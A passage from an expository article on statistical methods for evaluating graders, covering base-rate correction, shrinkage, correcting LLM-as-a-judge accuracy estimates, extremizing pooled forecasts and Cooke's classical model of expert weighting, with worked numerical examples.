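Without the shift, the gap between the best and worst systems shrinks from 70 percentage points to 25. The curve moves every system's score towards the accuracy of the calibration set, so weak systems score too high and strong ones too low.

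The problem is that π₁ is the system's accuracy, which the evaluation was meant to find. The evaluator can instead estimate it from the grader's probabilities on the new answers. The evaluator starts with a guess of 50%, averages the corrected probabilities, uses that average as the new base rate, shifts the probabilities and averages again. For the system that is right 90% of the time, the averages go 64%, 73%, 78% and eventually settle at 90%. This procedure finds the base rate that makes the grader's probabilities most likely. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) proves that the likelihood has no false peaks where such a search could get stuck. In the paper's tests on machine classifiers, the approach beat two newer methods, provided that a suitable calibration step came first.

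Both the shift and the search assume that the grader rates correct and wrong answers each as she did before, and that only the proportion of correct answers has changed. Statisticians call this label shift. It implies that her chance of rating a random correct answer above a random wrong one stays the same. If that chance differs on the new items, label shift is false, as *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) points out. To check this, an evaluator needs to know whether some of the new system's answers are correct, and finding the same chance doesn't prove label shift.

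There is direct evidence that human graders adjust for the base rate themselves. In the student experiments that Epping and colleagues analysed, people who knew that blasts were rare missed more of them and raised fewer false alarms, and the reverse happened when blasts were common. An evaluator who then added the full base-rate shift would partly count it twice. Feedback also affects which errors graders make. In the field experiment on DiagnosUs, 20% of the unlabelled images always showed blasts, but users missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms when half of the feedback images showed blasts than when 20% did. Epping and colleagues therefore suggest keeping two sets of known items, one that matches the real base rate for measuring graders and another for giving them feedback.

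### Harder and easier items

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern known as the hard–easy effect. Suppose half the claims are true and a grader always says 0.8 or 0.2. If she is on the right side of 0.5 for 90% of easy claims, her correction curve should have a slope of 1.58, which turns 0.8 into 0.9. If she is on the right side for only 60% of hard claims, the slope should be 0.29, which turns 0.8 into 0.6. Using the easy curve on the hard claims would increase her calibration error from 0.2 with no correction to 0.3.

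Merkle shows mathematically in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* that some of the effect is an illusion. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of correct judgments, so good luck on a test makes the test look easier and the grader less overconfident. A grader who says 0.8 on every question, and has exactly an 80% chance of being right on each, will often get 72% or less on one batch of 25 questions and 88% or more on another. She will seem overconfident on the first batch and underconfident on the second, even though her probabilities need no correction.

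Merkle also finds that people whose stated confidence includes random error show the effect, as long as the variance of that error is below a threshold. The threshold is between 0.089 and 0.207 for the mixes of questions he tries, while estimates of the variance from real experiments are between 0.015 and 0.03. The effect is therefore nearly universal and doesn't help much to explain why a particular grader is miscalibrated. An evaluator who wants separate curves for hard and easy items should sort the items by something other than how well that grader did on them, such as topic or other graders' results.

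Separate curves may not be enough. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a study of language models as judges, found that hard and easy items with the same raw score could differ in how often the judge was right. Correcting for difficulty reduced the problem but didn't remove it, and the paper recommends choosing calibration items at random across the full range of difficulty. The resulting curve is right on average for that range, but it may not hold for a stronger system, whose remaining mistakes may be harder to spot than any in the calibration set.

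### Small calibration sets

A curve can fail on new items even when nothing else has changed, because it has fitted chance patterns in the calibration items. This overfitting gets worse with fewer items and more flexible curves. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, a calibration set of about 100 items cut the judges' average log score by 93%, while much smaller sets cut it by 40% to 54% and hardly changed accuracy. Human graders may need more or fewer items, but even 100 is a lot to ask of each person.

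The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each grader's curve towards the group's. The hierarchical model in the previous section did this automatically, but it is also easy to do by hand. If the graders' true slopes have variance V and one grader's fitted slope has a squared standard error of S, her own slope gets a weight of V/(V + S) and the group's average slope gets the rest.

Suppose the average slope is 0.8, true slopes have a standard deviation of 0.3, and one grader's slope, estimated from 20 items, is 1.6 with a standard error of 0.4. The weight on her own slope is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.36, so her shrunken slope is 1.09. This changes a stated 0.9 to 0.92, while her own slope would change it to 0.97. With 200 items and the same estimated slope, the squared standard error would fall to 0.016, the weight would rise to 0.85 and the shrunken slope would be 1.48. Shrinkage makes the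 correction somewhat less accurate for a truly unusual grader, but after 20 items an evaluator can't tell whether she is unusual or just lucky.

Putting all the weight on the group gives every grader the same curve or set of error rates. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* (2026) compared this with individual estimates for volunteers who graded telescope images of possible gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them. Estimating the group's skill took about 500 classifications for each of four grades, pooled across all the volunteers, and adding more made little difference. Individual estimates needed more images with known grades but were more informative about the images that mattered most.

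Epping and colleagues also favour correcting the crowd rather than each person, because individual curves can be unstable and overcorrect. Some of their DiagnosUs users had only about 67 images to fit a curve to, including about 13 of blasts. When blasts were rare among the feedback images, individual correction raised the average miss rate from 35–40% to about 60% and cut the false alarm rate from 10–15% to about 3%.

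This may be less of a failure than it looks, because with 20% blasts, those error rates imply that overall accuracy rose from 80–85% to about 86%. When the rarer answer is true only a fifth of the time, a mediocre grader should seldom be more than 50% sure of it. But applying the cutoff to the corrected probabilities would have reduced the share of images labelled "blast" from roughly 22% to 10%, about half the true share, so a system scored this way would get a badly wrong result. Averaging well-calibrated probabilities instead of applying a cutoff would avoid this. Epping and colleagues took a different approach and corrected the crowd's average as well, after which the crowd missed about 9% of blasts, with about 3% false alarms.

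### Correcting the score instead of the judgments

If the aim is a single accuracy figure, the evaluator can leave every judgment alone and correct the total. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a 1978 formula from disease screening to language models that label answers "correct" or "incorrect". A judge makes two kinds of error. Let e₁ be the share of correct answers it fails and e₀ the share of wrong answers it passes. If the system's true accuracy is θ, the judge's pass rate r is:

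r = θ(1 − e₁) + (1 − θ)e₀

Solving for θ gives the corrected accuracy:

θ = (r − e₀)/(1 − e₀ − e₁)

Suppose the judge passes 660 of 1,000 answers. On a calibration set of 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, it failed 10 of the correct ones and passed 30 of the wrong ones. The corrected accuracy is (0.66 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30 − 0.10) = 0.60. Its variance has three parts, one from the n test answers and one each from the m₁ correct and m₀ wrong calibration answers:

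variance = [r(1 − r)/n + θ²e₁(1 − e₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²e₀(1 − e₀)/m₀]/(1 − e₀ − e₁)²

Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary successes and failures to the counts, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples. The 95% confidence interval here is 0.50 to 0.70. An evaluator who ignored the judge's errors would report 0.63 to 0.69, which excludes the corrected value. About three quarters of the variance comes from the calibration set, so judging a million more answers would reduce the margin of error only from about 0.10 to 0.09.

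The correction doesn't need the calibration set to have the same base rate as the test. For the grader who gave the high number to 74% of answers, the formula gives (0.74 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20 − 0.20) = 0.90, the same result as the repeated averaging. In simulations, Lee and colleagues kept the system's accuracy at 50% and varied the share of correct answers in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. Their estimate stayed unbiased, while the alternatives they tried did not. But the formula still requires each of the two error rates to be the same on both sets, and it doesn't identify which of the 1,000 answers were wrong.

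*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what happens when the error rates differ between systems. Two language models judged the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both small and now outdated, gave to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points.

| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw verdicts | Formula, one calibration set for both | PPI++, separate calibration sets |
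|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The formula divides by 1 − e₀ − e₁, which is close to zero for a poor judge, so it magnified the mismatch. The corrected scores put the better model far behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Using the formula with separate calibration sets removed the false certainty, but the biology intervals were then too wide to be useful.

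PPI++ starts from the share of correct answers in the calibration set and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the test and calibration answers. For a poor judge that fraction is near zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the calibration answers, whose correctness is known. In biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

Fiedler prefers PPI++ and Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula, mainly because they have different calibration sets in mind. If the calibration items are a random sample of the tested system's own answers, the base rates match by design and PPI++ is the safer choice. If the calibration set is an old one from other systems, the older formula can adjust for a new base rate, but nobody has checked whether the error rates still apply.

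### Human graders and missing outcomes

The formula works just as well for a human grader checked against outcomes as for a language model checked against human labels. It also works on raw probabilities, without a cutoff. If graders average 0.85 on correct answers and 0.55 on wrong ones, and they average 0.76 on a new system's answers, the system's accuracy is (0.76 − 0.55)/(0.85 − 0.55) = 70%.

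It is harder to assume constant error rates for human graders than for a language model. The model can get the same prompt every time, while people get tired, learn, react to the base rate and may find one system more persuasive than another. Suppose graders failed 10% of correct answers and passed 20% of wrong ones when half the answers were wrong. On a system that is right 90% of the time, they relax, failing only 3% of correct answers and passing 50% of wrong ones. Their pass rate is 92.3%, and the formula, using the original error rates, gives an accuracy of 103%. An evaluator would see that this is impossible, but a smaller change in the graders' habits would produce a wrong number that is believable.

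An evaluator who can get outcomes for the tested system's answers may do better without graders. In the worked case, using the judge with 200 calibration items gave a margin of error of about 0.10, while checking a random 200 of the system's answers against outcomes, without the judge, would give 0.07. Under a condition Lee and colleagues derive, a judge who is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers has to be right at least 85% of the time to beat this, even with unlimited judgments. None of the seven language models they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. Graders are more useful when outcomes for the new system are slow, expensive or impossible to get.

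When there are no trustworthy outcomes, the evaluator can use an expert panel's verdicts instead. The corrected score then estimates how often the panel would pass the system, so it includes any mistakes the panel makes. Lee and colleagues assume that people don't disagree, or that some agreed procedure has resolved their disagreement. They suggest that where people systematically disagree, the target may have to be the spread of their judgments instead of a single accuracy.

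An evaluator without even a panel can only try a range of plausible error rates. Suppose the pass rate is 66%. If graders fail 10% of correct answers and pass 30% of wrong ones, the implied accuracy is 60%. If both rates are 5%, it is 68%, and if graders fail 20% of correct answers and pass 10% of wrong ones, it is 80%. Reporting the whole range of implied accuracies is better than assuming one pair of error rates and presenting the result as the corrected accuracy.

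## Extremizing the average of several graders

Evaluators often ask several graders about each answer and average their probabilities. The average can be badly calibrated even if every grader is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a system gives 200 answers, half of them correct, and two graders each rate every answer either 0.7 or 0.3. Each gives 0.7 to 70 of the 100 correct answers and 30 of the 100 wrong ones, so 70% of the answers she rates 0.7 are correct, as they should be. If the two graders make their mistakes independently, their ratings combine like this:

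| Ratings | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Average rating | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.7 | 49 | 9 | 0.7 | 84% |
| One 0.7, one 0.3 | 42 | 42 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Both 0.3 | 9 | 49 | 0.3 | 16% |

When both graders say 0.7, the average is 0.7, but 84% of those answers are correct. Two graders who independently lean the same way are better evidence than one, and an average can't reflect this because it always falls between the lowest and highest numbers given. Averaging still lowers the Brier score from 0.21 for either grader alone to 0.193. Extremizing the average, by changing 0.7 to 0.84 and 0.3 to 0.16, lowers it further to 0.181.

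### The theorem

In *Combining probability forecasts* (2010), Ranjan and Gneiting proved that this is a general problem. A weighted average of two or more calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and underconfident, unless the forecasts are always identical. For two graders with equal weights, the proof is short. Let V₁ and V₂ be the variances of their probabilities and D the average squared difference between them. Then:

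covariance of the average with the outcome = (V₁ + V₂)/2

variance of the average = (V₁ + V₂)/2 − D/4

The first line is true because a calibrated probability's covariance with the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false) equals its own variance. Dividing the average's covariance with the outcome by the average's variance gives the slope of the straight line that best predicts outcomes from the average. The slope would be 1 if the average were calibrated, but it is above 1 whenever the graders sometimes disagree (D > 0). In the example, V₁ and V₂ are both 0.04, D is 0.067 and the slope is 1.72.

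The line passes through the base rate because calibrated probabilities average to it. So the average is too close to the base rate, which is 0.5 here but often isn't. Satopää and Ungar (2015) therefore define extremizing as moving a weighted average away from the overall mean of the quantity being forecast. Many other researchers define it as moving away from 0.5, which causes a problem later in this section.

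The theorem also requires calibrated graders, and real ones are often overconfident. If each grader's 0.7 should have been 0.6, the two independent judgments together justify only 0.69. The plain average of 0.7 is then almost exactly right, because the graders' overconfidence offsets the underconfidence that averaging introduces. An evaluator who extremized without checking for overconfidence would make the numbers worse.

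### Two reasons and a formula

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes two separate effects that pull the average too close to 0.5. One comes from random error near the ends of the probability scale. If three graders should all say 0.95, one might mistakenly say 0.99 and another 0.81, because there is much more room for error below 0.95 than above it. The average is then 0.92, but the median and the average of the log-odds both still give 0.95.

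The other effect arises because each grader has seen only part of the evidence. A sensible grader therefore stays close to her starting probability, and she can't account for what the others have seen. If five graders start from 0.5 and each reach 0.6 on independent evidence, their combined evidence justifies 0.88. This effect distorts the median and the average log-odds as well as the average probability. Baron and colleagues suggest that comparing the median with the average could, in principle, help distinguish the two effects.

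The usual correction is the logit formula, which averages the graders' log-odds and multiplies the result by a factor a:

pooled log-odds = a × (average of the graders' log-odds)

The five graders of the chemistry answer gave probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Their average log-odds are 1.14, which corresponds to a probability of 0.76. A factor of 2 doubles the log-odds to 2.27, a probability of 0.91. Applying the same factor to the log-odds of their average probability, 0.74, gives a probability of 0.89. In both versions, extremizing is an LLO correction of the pooled number with slope a and intercept zero, so it changes no labels at a cutoff of 0.5.

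If the evaluator uses the probability itself as the grade, though, the system earns 0.91 points for the chemistry answer instead of 0.76, and the evaluator needs a good reason for the difference.

### What happened in forecasting tournaments

Most of the evidence comes from geopolitical tournaments that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began sponsoring in 2011. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested the logit formula on forecasts of 69 events by more than 1,300 people. The formula beat several common ways of pooling forecasts. Turner and colleagues got their 26.7% improvement over the plain average by using a similar formula with an intercept on forecasts from the same kind of tournament.

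The right factor is much less certain. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, an online review of pooling methods, Satopää and colleagues put the factor with the best Brier score between 1.161 and 3.921. For the chemistry answer, those two factors give probabilities of 0.79 and 0.99. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, another online analysis, gives this freedom to choose the factor as a reason to be sceptical of extremizing. With only a few dozen outcomes, the factor that did best may have done so by luck.

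In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar used the forecasts for each event to calculate how far to extremize, instead of fitting a factor to past outcomes. Their data covered 123 events, of which 23 happened, with 17 to 34 forecasts per event. The forecasts came from 44 "superforecasters", whom the organizers had picked from the top 1% of the previous year's participants.

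| Pooling method | Brier score | Miscalibration | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 0.132 | 0.026 | 0.045 |
| Average the log-odds | 0.128 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar's model | 0.123 | 0.020 | 0.049 |

Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.152. The improvement over averaging log-odds is small, and the researchers present the test as an illustration, not a thorough evaluation. Still, most of the improvement comes from better calibration, as the theorem would predict.

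### The argument from different information

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar also give the clearest argument for extremizing. It has four premises:

1. Each forecaster's probability is calibrated, given the information she uses.
2. All forecasters start from the same prior, which is the probability they would give without any specific evidence.
3. Their forecasts differ only because they use different information.
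4. No forecaster uses all the information that the group has between them.

Someone who had all the group's information would therefore usually be further from the prior than the average forecast is, though not always, because the pieces of evidence may conflict. In the researchers' model, moving the average slightly further from the prior is more likely to improve it than to worsen it.

The model treats a claim as true if the sum of a great many small pieces of evidence is positive. Each of N forecasters sees a share δ of the evidence, and any two of them have a share λ of theirs in common. The best pooled forecast multiplies the average by this factor, on a scale similar to log-odds (the probit scale, which is based on the normal distribution):

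factor = γ√(1 − δ)/√(1 − γδ), where γ = N/(1 + (N − 1)λ)

If the five chemistry graders each used 30% of the relevant evidence, the result would depend on the overlap as follows:

| Evidence that two graders have in common | Factor | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 1.24 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1.97 | 0.91 |

Evaluators can't look up δ and λ, but they can use the model to estimate them from the forecasts. Well-informed forecasters tend to give probabilities far from the prior, and forecasters with the same information tend to give similar probabilities. This works only if the premises are true. Otherwise, an overconfident grader would appear well informed and a grader with an unusually strict standard would appear to have private evidence, so the average would be extremized without extra information to justify it.

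The theory does explain why the average of a team of superforecasters often needed little or no extremizing in the tournaments. Superforecasters know a lot, but they share it with their teammates, so each forecast already contains most of the team's information. Expertise can therefore raise the right extremizing factor if the experts have different specialities, or lower it if they have all read the same things.

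The third premise seems to me the weakest for graders, and it is the one an evaluator should check first.

The rival view is that everyone is trying to estimate the same true probability and makes small, independent errors, in which case averaging log-odds is enough without extremizing. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar reject this view for forecasters because it implies that all forecasters apply the same procedures to the same data. But that is a fair description of graders who follow one rubric to judge one answer.

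### Graders who read the same answer

Suppose half of all answers are correct, and two calibrated graders each give an answer a 0.7 probability of being correct. A probability of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3, so each grader's evidence multiplies the even starting odds by 7/3. If their evidence is independent, the pooled odds are 49 to 9, a probability of 0.84. If they have the same evidence, the second report adds no information and the pooled probability is 0.7.

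Graders who read the same AI output share much of their evidence. If both say 0.7 because the explanation is fluent and the figure looks about right, 0.7 is the right pooled value. But if one grader redoes the arithmetic while the other remembers the reaction from a textbook, their reports would be closer to independent. An evaluator with a calibration set can check this by looking at the answers that both graders rated about 0.7. If about 84% of them are correct, the graders' evidence is nearly independent. If about 70% are correct, extremizing would make the pooled value overconfident.

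When each grader checks a different part, the right combined probability can be even more extreme. Suppose an answer is correct only if both halves are right, the halves are independent and equally likely to be right, and 50% of answers are correct. Each half is then right 71% of the time. A grader who checks only the first half and finds it flawless can't justify a probability above 0.71 for the whole answer, because she knows nothing about the second half. If both graders say 0.7, each is almost certain about her own half, and the answer has a 98% chance of being correct. If one says 0.7 and the other has found a likely error and says 0.1, the chance is 14%, far below their average of 0.4.

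This assumes that both graders were estimating the chance that the whole answer is correct. If each was estimating only the chance that her own half is correct, two estimates of 0.7 would mean a 49% chance that the whole answer is correct. An evaluator who divides a long proof or report among graders has to tell them which probability to estimate before choosing a pooling formula.

### When most answers are correct

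Now suppose that 80% of the system's answers are correct and the graders know this. A calibrated grader who says 0.7 has found evidence against the answer. The starting odds are 4 to 1 and hers are 7 to 3, so her evidence multiplies the odds by 0.58. Two such reports, if independent, lower the odds to 1.36 to 1, a probability of 0.58. Extremizing away from 0.5 would have raised 0.7 to 0.84, because it treats each report as evidence that the answer is correct.

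In general, for k graders with independent evidence:

pooled log-odds = sum of the graders' log-odds − (k − 1) × log-odds of the base rate

The subtraction is there because every grader has already included the base rate, and it should count only once. If the graders don't know the base rate and start from 0.5, their reports leave it out and the evaluator has to add it. Two independent 0.7s then give 0.96. The same pair of numbers can therefore mean very different things:

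| What the two graders' 0.7s are based on | Share of answers correct | Right pooled value |
|---|---|---|
| The same evidence | 50% | 0.70 |
| Independent evidence | 50% | 0.84 |
| Independent evidence, base rate included | 80% | 0.58 |
| Independent evidence, starting from 0.5 | 80% | 0.96 |
| Different halves, rating the whole answer | 50% | 0.98 |
| Different halves, each rating her own | 50% | 0.49 |

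Moving the average from 0.7 to 0.58 is anti-extremizing if the reference point is 0.5. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019) argue that the reference point should be the base rate. By their definition, the move is ordinary extremizing, because it takes the average further from the base rate of 0.8. They use "anti-extremizing" only for moving the average towards the base rate, which can be right when forecasters share information.

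In one of their examples, two experts estimate the chance that a new borrower will default. Before seeing any data, they consider every default rate equally likely. Each then sees what happened to two past loans. The first expert sees two defaults and says 0.75, and the second sees one default and says 0.5, for an average of 0.625. If the four loans were all different, three of the four defaulted and the right estimate is 0.667, further from the starting point of 0.5. But if both experts saw one of the same loans, it must have been a default, since the first expert saw only defaults. Two of three loans then defaulted, and the right estimate is 0.6, lower than the average, which counted the shared default twice.

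Lichtendahl and colleagues tested a pooling formula that includes the base rate on about 1.06 million home loans, 8.5% of which defaulted, and about 73,000 used cars, 12.3% of which were bad buys. The formula moved the average towards the base rate in about a fifth of cases. Its log scores (lower is better) were 0.2327 for loans and 0.2925 for cars, compared with 0.2347 and 0.2966 for the plain average. The logit formula did almost as well, at 0.2329 and 0.2928. The forecasts came from three machine-learning models, and the researchers left human judgments for future work.

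In the published version, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, which covers more data sets, the formula anti-extremized in 18% to 73% of cases. It did so much more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate, so evaluators can treat such a split as a warning sign against extremizing. For example, if 80% of answers are usually correct, ratings of 0.7 and 0.9 fall on opposite sides of the base rate, even though both are well above 0.5.

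### Estimating what the graders started from

On a new kind of question, the evaluator may not know the graders' shared prior, the probability they started from before seeing any evidence of their own. *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs* (Peker and Wilkening, 2025) estimates this prior by asking each person to also guess the average of everyone else's probabilities. Someone with no evidence of her own expects that average to equal her own probability. Someone whose evidence has pushed her above the prior expects the average to be above it too, but by less. The prior is therefore the probability at which people's guesses about the others match their own probabilities.

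To find that point, Peker and Wilkening fit a straight line that predicts the guesses from the probabilities. If the line has an intercept of 0.35 and a slope of 0.5, the estimated prior is 0.35/(1 − 0.5) = 0.7. They then move the average away from it:

new log-odds = average's log-odds + g × (average's log-odds − prior's log-odds)

With an average of 0.62, a prior of 0.7 and g = 2, the new probability is 0.44. Extremizing away from 0.5 with the same g would give 0.81.

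In a preliminary version of their paper, Peker and Wilkening (2022) test this on 910 judgment tasks about science, US state capitals, art prices and American football, most with about 80 to 100 participants. One statement was "Jacksonville is the capital city of Florida", which is false but sounds plausible because Jacksonville is a large city. The average probability was above 0.5 for 263 of the 473 false statements, so extremizing away from 0.5 would have made all 263 averages less accurate.

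| | Moved the right way from 0.5 | Moved the right way from the estimated prior |
|---|---|---|
| True statements (437) | 416 | 270 |
| False statements (473) | 210 | 433 |
| All statements (910) | 626 | 703 |

The method was better overall but much worse on true statements. Some of its moves in the wrong direction may have been harmless, since a true statement that drops from 0.62 to 0.53 is still above 0.5. Its probabilities were better calibrated than those from ordinary extremizing, especially with g at 2 or 2.5.

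A confident but wrong AI answer could easily mislead graders as the Jacksonville statement did, by giving them all the same wrong first impression. The method is attractive for grading because it needs no known outcomes. But it assumes that the evidence for true and false claims is equally strong on average, and a line fitted to five graders would be far less reliable than one fitted to 80. Even with the larger groups, two of the estimated priors were below 0 or above 1. When the evaluator has a calibration set that resembles the new answers, using that set's base rate is simpler.

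### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

The evaluator also has to decide whether to average probabilities or log-odds before extremizing. The choice hardly matters for the chemistry answer, where averaging probabilities gives 0.74 and averaging log-odds gives 0.76. It matters much more when a grader gives a number close to 0 or 1. If four graders say 0.8 and the fifth says 0.01, averaging probabilities gives 0.64 and averaging log-odds gives 0.55. If the fifth says 0.001, averaging probabilities still gives 0.64, but averaging log-odds gives 0.43, which changes the label to "incorrect".

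People who favour log-odds see this sensitivity as an advantage, because a grader who gives a probability that low may have found a fatal error. Log-odds also avoid the problem of random errors near the ends of the scale. If every grader later sees the same new evidence and agrees on its strength, averaging log-odds gives the same result whether they update before or after pooling, a property that averaging probabilities lacks.

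*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, argues the opposite. Suppose exactly one of three claims is true, and each of three experts gives a different claim 50% and the other two 25% each. By symmetry, every claim should get one third. Averaging log-odds gives each claim 32.5%, so the total is 97.5%. The evaluator could scale the numbers up to 100%, but then the pooled probability of one claim would depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two. This would be a problem for graders who spread their probability over the five levels of a quality rating.

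The essay also notes that averaging probabilities is exactly right when one expert has considered all the evidence, the others add nothing, and nobody can tell which expert is the good one. Averaging probabilities also limits the damage a careless grader can do, while a single answer close enough to zero can lower the average log-odds by any amount.

A commenter on the essay simulated experts looking at the same developing story at random times. Whoever looked last knows everything the others know, and later forecasts tend to be more extreme. Averaging log-odds did better across a wide range of settings because it gives extreme forecasts more influence. Extremizing would make no sense there, since the other experts have nothing to add to what the last one knows. A panel in which some graders skim the answer and others work through it would be fairly similar. The commenter also noted that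 averaging log-odds consistently beats averaging probabilities on yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, as it did for the superforecasters.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, connect the choice of average to the scoring rule. Averaging probabilities gives the largest guaranteed improvement in Brier score over picking a grader at random, and averaging log-odds does the same for the log score. For the chemistry answer, the average probability beats a random grader's expected Brier score by 0.0104, and the average log-odds beat a random grader's expected log score by 0.032. Both margins are the same whether the answer is correct or wrong.

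This guarantee holds regardless of what the graders know, so it can't justify extremizing. For a yes/no claim with careful graders, the tournament results favour averaging log-odds, with each rating limited to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99. Averaging probabilities is safer for ratings with several levels, or when graders might click the wrong end of the scale. Whether a lone 0.01 should outweigh four 0.8s depends mostly on how often that grader's very low ratings have been right before.

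## Weighting graders by their track record

"Track-record weighting" can refer to three different methods. The first keeps only the graders with the best records and weights them equally. The second keeps everyone but gives more weight to those who have been more accurate. The third weights graders by how much they improve the pooled judgment, so a grader's weight also depends on what the others already know.

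Suppose three graders have been right on 90%, 70% and 70% of past yes/no items, and they make their mistakes independently. If each is equally accurate on true and false claims, Bayes' theorem gives each vote a weight equal to the log-odds of the grader's accuracy. That is 2.20 for the first grader and 0.85 for each of the others. The first grader outvotes the other two combined, but three graders at 70% would outvote her. A grader who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. If the graders state probabilities and the evaluator has already corrected them using a separate recalibration curve for each grader, that correction has already done much of this weighting.

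### Cooke's classical model

The best-known method of weighting experts by performance is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues introduced in the 1980s. Analysts have used it for volcanic eruptions, melting ice sheets and invasive carp. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the steps:

1. **Seed questions.** The experts answer questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a median, a low value that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Many studies use ten seed questions, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15.
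2. **Calibration score.** The three numbers divide the scale into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss those shares by at least as much through bad luck.
3. **Information score.** This measures how concentrated the expert's estimates are, compared with spreading the probability evenly over the whole plausible range.
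4. **Weight and cut-off.** The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the weight, but gives zero weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off. The usual cut-off is the one that gives the pooled estimates the best combined score on the seed questions.

With ten seed questions, an expert whose intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 true values gets a calibration score of 0.83, the highest possible. Counts of 1, 6, 2 and 1 give 0.39, and counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3 give 0.002. If these experts' information scores are 0.5, 1.2 and 2.0, multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.42, 0.47 and 0.004. A cut-off of 0.05 removes the third expert and leaves the others with 47% and 53% of the weight. Being more specific can therefore earn one well-calibrated expert more weight than another, but it can't make up for bad calibration. Hanea and Nane caution against making much of a difference like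 0.83 versus 0.39, although the first score counts for twice as much in the formula.

The cut-off matters a lot because 73% of 322 experts in studies before 2006 had calibration scores below 0.05. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) says that theory requires a cut-off above zero but doesn't determine its value. Some practitioners set it low enough that every expert keeps some weight, which doesn't really fit the theory but has worked well.

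An evaluator could use the classical model directly if graders were estimating a quantity, such as how many hours a task would take a skilled person. The model is much less suitable when graders give probabilities that an answer is correct. The version for probabilities uses a different calibration score that needs many more seed questions, and hardly anyone has applied this version.

Giving priority to calibration is also questionable when the evaluator can correct miscalibration. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, imagine two forecasters who each make 1,000 forecasts of rain, using the same ten probabilities from 5% to 95% equally often. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days with a forecast below 50% and on 99% of the other days. The second has the better Brier score (0.09 versus 0.17,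 on the scale used here), which Nane and Cooke consider a reason not to judge experts by that score. But a recalibration curve would lower the second forecaster's score to 0.01 and leave the first's unchanged, so an evaluator who can fit such a curve should prefer the second as a grader.

### Performance weights on new questions

Performance weights should look good on the questions used to set them, so they need to be tested on other questions. The fairest test would use the quantities the experts were hired to estimate, but their true values rarely become known. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore took the seed questions, whose answers are known, from 33 studies. They split each study's questions in every possible way, setting the weights on one part and testing them on the rest. When 80% of the questions were used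 to set the weights, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least 26 wins would be 0.001. The combined score was typically 1.44 times as high as with equal weights, down from 3.36 times when the same questions were used for both setting and testing.

The advantage came from more specific estimates. On new questions, the performance-weighted estimates had about twice the information score of the equally weighted ones, but only about 75% of their calibration score. Colson and Cooke consider this loss small because calibration scores often vary by several orders of magnitude between experts. An evaluator who mainly wants calibrated numbers could still choose equal weights. Performance weights helped more when the panel included a well-calibrated expert. The typical ratio was 1.54 when the best expert's calibration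 score was above 0.05 and 1.14 otherwise.

Earlier tests were less favourable. Clemen left out one seed question at a time and found that performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (Lin and Cheng, 2009) used the same approach on 40 studies and, by Colson and Cooke's account, found no significant difference.

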